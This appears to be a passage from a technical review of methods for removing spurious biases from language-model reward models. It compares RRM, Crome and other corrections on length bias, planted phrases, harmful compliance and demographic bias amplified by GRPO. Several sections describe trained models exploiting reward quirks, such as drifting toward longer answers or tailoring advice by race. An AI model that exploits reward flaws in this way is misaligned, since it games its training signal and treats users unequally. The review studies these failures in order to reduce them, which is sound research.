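| Several raters | No spurious feature influences every rater | Every rater likes longer answers |

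Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable, up to a reversible transformation, if the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment. But no term in CausalRM's loss compares environments, so the theorem describes a different training procedure from the one they tested.

The theorem for a recorded stand-in, such as a length label, is closer to the actual method, CARD. It requires only two values of the label, provided that every event involving the spurious part becomes more or less likely when the label changes. CARD trains an encoder to rebuild the text and adds a penalty that makes the relevant part independent of the label. It was tested with small BERT-based models on data where the phrase "Yes, you are right." predicted the chosen answer. As that link weakened or reversed, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the MMD penalty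 and 47% for an ordinary model. Like the MMD penalty, CARD discards some information about accuracy if accurate answers tend to be longer.

The theorem for several raters does not require a recorded feature. It assumes that each rater's reward is a linear function of some of the hidden features, and shows that a model can then recover the features that all raters use. Keeping only those features would remove jargon if only some raters liked it. It would also remove accuracy if even one rater ignored it, and keep length if every rater preferred longer answers. The experiments test only the version with a recorded stand-in.

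## Whether the trained language model improves too

Developers train reward models in order to select or improve a language model's responses, so removing a bias from the reward is useful only if those responses get better. A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee this. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning responds to the size of reward differences, whereas benchmark accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

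$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely before training, but the longer one gets 0.2 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model writes the longer response $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the shorter. Reducing the bonus to 0.05 lowers the ratio to 1.65, but at $\beta = 0.02$ the same 0.05 bonus gives a ratio of 12. A bonus too small to change many rankings can therefore change what a language model writes. This affects DPO less when the reward model only picks the best and worst responses, because the size of the reward difference then has no effect.

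### RRM on AlpacaEval

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it with DPO on its own responses, once with labels from the ordinary reward model and once with labels from RRM. On AlpacaEval 2, the RRM labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.46% to 52.49% and shortened the average response from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The overall MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31. ODIN gave a slightly higher MT-Bench score (8.39) and even shorter responses, but a lower length-controlled win rate (48.29%).

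Without the correction for length, the win rate rose only from 41.07% to 43.31%, which is little more than the sampling error on 805 instructions. Most of the 19-point gain therefore comes from the correction. The result is still an improvement, since the judge tends to favour longer answers and RRM's were 29% shorter.

Best-of-N selection gives stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues used reward models of two sizes to choose among responses from the same 9B language model.

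| Reward model size and N | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary (%) | Length-controlled win rate, RRM (%) | Characters, ordinary | Characters, RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, N = 8 | 36.87 | 47.68 | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| 9B, N = 64 | 40.52 | 62.82 | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| 2B, N = 8 | 44.21 | 54.37 | 2,264 | 1,749 |
| 2B, N = 64 | 47.32 | 60.42 | 2,316 | 1,870 |

The responses RRM chose were 19% to 42% shorter, yet their win rate without length control still rose by 1.4 to 5.4 points. Benchmark accuracy can also be misleading. Of the two ordinary models, the 9B scored almost ten points higher than the 2B on RewardBench, but it chose longer responses and had lower length-controlled win rates.

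The length correction also has a weakness. AlpacaEval estimates one length effect across all instructions, while best-of-N selection compares responses to a single prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that the effect of length can vary with the instruction and the set of candidates. In its best-of-64 experiments, an existing method for calibrating rewards reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but it could still miss or overcorrect the length bias within a prompt. Length biases in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel, as the rewards for type A and type B answers did. The rise in RRM's uncorrected win rates is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the length correction.

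### A planted opening phrase

To test an artifact whose effect they knew, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and to none of the rejected ones. The response with the phrase therefore wins in essentially every original pair where the phrase appears. RRM's mismatched pairs weaken this link. Before filtering, the response with the phrase would win 56% of the pairs that have a winner and contain the phrase in only one response.

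Liu and colleagues then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to each response with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and had each reward model pick one. At a rate of 5%, a reward model that ignored the phrase would pick a response containing it about 5% of the time. One that always picked a response with the phrase if there was one would do so 34% of the time with 8 responses and 96% with 64. RRM was more robust to the phrase than the ordinary model. In a second experiment, which put 10% of chosen responses in bold and added an emoji to 10%, RRM was also more robust to the emoji.

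All the candidates in these tests answered the prompt, so the results are evidence against the worry that RRM learns to ignore artifacts only in off-topic responses. RRM reduced the bias but did not remove it. The tests also covered only selection. Liu and colleagues inserted the phrase themselves, so the tests do not show whether a language model trained with either reward would learn to write it.

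### The second study's longer answers

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the DPO comparison when they tested Crome. They also started from Gemma-2-9b-it and used pairwise reward models for RRM, Crome and the ordinary baseline, but RRM no longer shortened the responses.

| Reward model | First study: length-controlled / uncorrected win rate (%) | First study: length | Second study: length-controlled / uncorrected win rate (%) | Second study: length |
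|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5 / 41.1 | 2,416 | 52.4 / 77.7 | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 48.3 / 37.1 | 1,559 | 41.5 / 38.5 | 1,866 |
| RRM | 52.5 / 43.3 | 1,723 | 56.2 / 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | – | – | 59.9 / 78.5 | 3,445 |

RRM's advantage over the ordinary reward model shrank from 19 points to 4, and its responses became 6% longer instead of 29% shorter. Crome had the best length-controlled win rate, although its uncorrected win rate was about a point below RRM's. ODIN went from beating the ordinary model by 15 points to losing by 11, so short responses alone don't guarantee a high length-controlled score.

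The two studies differed in several ways that might explain this.

| | Liu and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | 700,000 from eight sources | About 60,000 from UltraFeedback |
| RRM's training examples | 2.4 million | About 230,000 |
| Updates to the RRM reward model | About 18,750 | About 900 |
| Responses sampled per DPO prompt | 5 | 4 |
| DPO training | One set of responses, up to two passes | Three rounds, with new responses each time |
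| DPO learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Part of the explanation may be that the second RRM reward model learned less from its smaller dataset. On RewardBench pairs whose correct answer was much shorter, it was right only 4 points more often than the ordinary model. But Crome was 20 points better than the ordinary model on the same pairs, and the language model trained with it still wrote responses only 4% shorter, so the smaller dataset can't be the whole explanation.

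Another possibility is that three rounds of DPO changed the language model much more. In the first study, the uncorrected win rate after DPO was 41% to 43%, lower than when the same reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses. In the second study, the uncorrected win rate reached 78% to 80% with every reward model except ODIN. Each round samples from a language model that the previous round may have made wordier, so the effect of even a slight preference for length can accumulate. ODIN's responses stayed short through all three rounds, which suggests that repeated training lengthens responses only if the reward still favours length or something correlated with it.

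Nobody has separated these explanations. It would be useful to run a single round of DPO with the UltraFeedback-trained reward models and, separately, three rounds with the original RRM. The results also omit the starting model's response length in the second study and the variation between DPO runs, so it is hard to judge how much of Crome's 3.7-point lead over RRM is noise.

Other debiasing methods have given broadly favourable results. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a reward model while it scores responses, without retraining it. Language models trained by DPO on the corrected labels had higher AlpacaEval win rates in most cases, with and without length control. Small corrected reward models gave results comparable to those from a 70B reward model, although losses on reward-model benchmarks could carry over to the trained language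 model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* reports shorter responses and higher length-controlled win rates in best-of-N selection. In the PPO experiments, the MMD penalty also reduced flattery and improved the balance between length and quality.

### Choosing responses with Crome

Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to select the best of N responses from Gemma-2-9b-it to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts. The pairwise reward model compared the first two responses, then compared each winner with the next response until none remained. GPT-4 judged the final choices.

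With 4 responses per prompt, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's on 28% of prompts and lost on 14%. With 32 responses, it won on 45% and lost on 22%. Crome's margins over RRM were nearly the same as these. Srivastava and colleagues correctly describe significant improvements at every number of responses, but the improvement doesn't become more reliable as that number grows. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of comparisons throughout. Its margin grew because ties became rarer, probably because the two reward models chose the same response less often. The comparison does not correct for response length.

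On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with checkable answers, Crome consistently chose correct solutions more often than the other two reward models. The differences were small, with all plotted accuracies between about 85% and 89%.

The safety results are less encouraging than they first appear. WildGuardTest measures how often a system complies with harmful requests, and the table shows this percentage for each reward model.

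| Responses per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76 | 32.47 | 32.18 |
| 8 | 38.49 | 38.24 | 36.42 |
| 32 | 42.11 | 41.70 | 39.39 |

Crome had the lowest rate of harmful compliance at each N, and its lead over the ordinary reward model grew from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. It refused harmless requests about as often as the others did. But harmful compliance rose with N for all three reward models. If Crome reliably preferred refusals to harmful answers, having more responses to choose from would have lowered the rate. Its 87% accuracy on RewardBench's Safety category did not carry over to these requests, perhaps because Gemma's harmful answers differ from those in the benchmark.

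### Corrections that fail after training

A correction can fail on responses that the language model later learns to write, even if it works on the responses used to design it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for every hundred words up to 300 words and nothing after that. A developer who studies only responses under 300 words would subtract 0.5 per hundred words, which removes the length bias among those responses. But between 300 and 600 words, the corrected reward falls by 1.5, which creates a bias towards shorter responses. Lamparth and colleagues call this a gap between measurement and optimisation.

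*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that responses became shorter or longer depending on how strongly the reward was corrected for length. It trains language models on a learned critic's score minus some fraction of a curve $b(\ell)$, which estimates how the score depends on the response length $\ell$. Four runs differed only in this fraction. Without a correction, short responses scored higher and the language model's responses became 35.2% shorter. With increasingly strong corrections, response length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and, when the full curve was subtracted, +33.6%.

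The paper interprets both directions of length change as exploitation of the reward. That seems right for the shortening, but longer reasoning can sometimes help with hard maths problems. The fully corrected run reached the highest peak score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for PPO trained on every correct label and 21.2% before training. Removing a bias can therefore raise the peak score even if it doesn't keep length stable.

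### Different answers for different people

Demir and colleagues at Meta studied what happens when a language model that hardly reacts to demographic details is trained with a reward model that does. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations without references to people. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on their matched prompts (black or white, female or male), using only pairs where the difference should not affect the answer.

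Ordinary GRPO raised the reward on separate prompts with no demographic content, but it also increased the differences between groups. It ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Scores also fell on all four criteria that three language models used to judge the open-ended responses: whether the advice would change with the person's group, whether the response assumed different abilities, whether its tone shifted, and whether it commented on identity without being asked.

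For instance, when a user asked how to help a white grandmother find a Medicare plan, the model trained with ordinary GRPO gave general advice. For a black grandmother, it called for "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". Each judge saw only one response and had to imagine the other version, so it could miss a quality gap between two answers that both seem sensible. The judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair, but averaging over many responses reduces the noise from their disagreements.

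Demir and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They took responses containing no demographic words that would need changing and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. Responses scored on average 0.243 higher under the white prompt than the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than the female one.

For race, the gap was 0.331 for responses written to the white prompt and 0.153 for those written to the black prompt. Let $c$ be a constant preference for the white prompt and $o$ a bonus for scoring a response under its own prompt. Then $c + o = 0.331$ and $c - o = 0.153$, which gives $c \approx 0.24$ and $o \approx 0.09$. For gender, $c \approx 0.23$ and $o \approx 0.15$.

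GRPO standardises each reward within the group of responses to one prompt:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The constant preference $c$ cancels, as any constant added under one prompt does, but the own-prompt bonus remains if some responses are more tailored to the group than others.

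Suppose half of the responses to each prompt are general and earn 1.0, while the other half are tailored to the person's group and earn 1.1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the standardised rewards are about −1 and +1. GRPO trains the model to tailor its answers under both prompts, and the two answers become less alike. If the responses to a prompt differ in no other way, a reward difference of 0.1 has the same effect as a difference of 10. Removing only the constant preference from the reward model would not change this.

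### Matching average rewards

Demir and colleagues compared several ways to connect the two prompts during training. If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average rewards for the two versions, their reward expectation matching minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$. In practice, it adds a correction to the standardised reward of each response:

$$-\alpha\,(\bar r_{-i} - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r_{-i}).$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and $\bar r'$ is the average for the paired prompt. Leaving out response $i$ prevents it from affecting the estimated gap that determines its own correction. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, and the average is 3 for the better-served prompt and 2 for the other. A response to the better-served prompt loses 0.1 if its reward is 4 and gains 0.1 if its reward is 2. The signs reverse for the other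 prompt. The correction slows improvement for the better-served group and speeds it up for the other.

The gap between $\mu$ and $\mu'$ still includes $c$, so the transformed version uses the comparison under a shared prompt described earlier, once for each prompt:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

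The function $\tau$ is the swap of demographic words. Its fixed rules leave "Black Friday" alone, but they also miss names and subtler cues.

Two simpler methods worked less well. One penalised differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The model then did well on multiple-choice tests, but its open-ended answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged. The other method averaged each response's rewards under both prompts, which doesn't penalise unequal treatment. A response with rewards of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it scores higher than one that gets 5 under both. After this training, a woman asking about mortgages still got the claim that women often prefer fixed rates, while a man got a neutral comparison.

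The transformed version had the highest judge scores and reached about the same reward as ordinary GRPO on prompts without demographic content, so the growing differences were not necessary for a higher reward. But no method prevented them entirely. Even with the transformed version, the reward model scored responses written for a prompt's own group 0.41 to 0.97 higher on average, compared with almost no difference before GRPO. BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, did not distinguish between the methods, and ordinary GRPO looked unbiased on it.

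These experiments kept the reward model fixed. Demir and colleagues did not test a reward model trained with the MMD penalty or FARO's constraints, so it remains unknown whether a less biased reward model would have prevented the differences from growing.

### When demographics are relevant

Some paired prompts should get different answers. A request for notable female film-makers needs different names from one for male film-makers, and a health risk may depend on sex. Using a policy written with experts, a language model labelled 1,737 of the dataset's 2,582 prompt pairs as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different ones. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either would be reasonable. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling involves contestable judgments.

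They then trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the correction only to pairs of prompts that needed the same answer. On prompts that needed different answers, judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with the correction. The corrected models also did better on pairs where either the same answer or different answers would be acceptable, whether or not the judges' criteria rewarded tailoring.

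The benchmark results were less favourable. The transformed version answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently. On DiscrimEval, the gap between groups grew as much as it did under ordinary GRPO.
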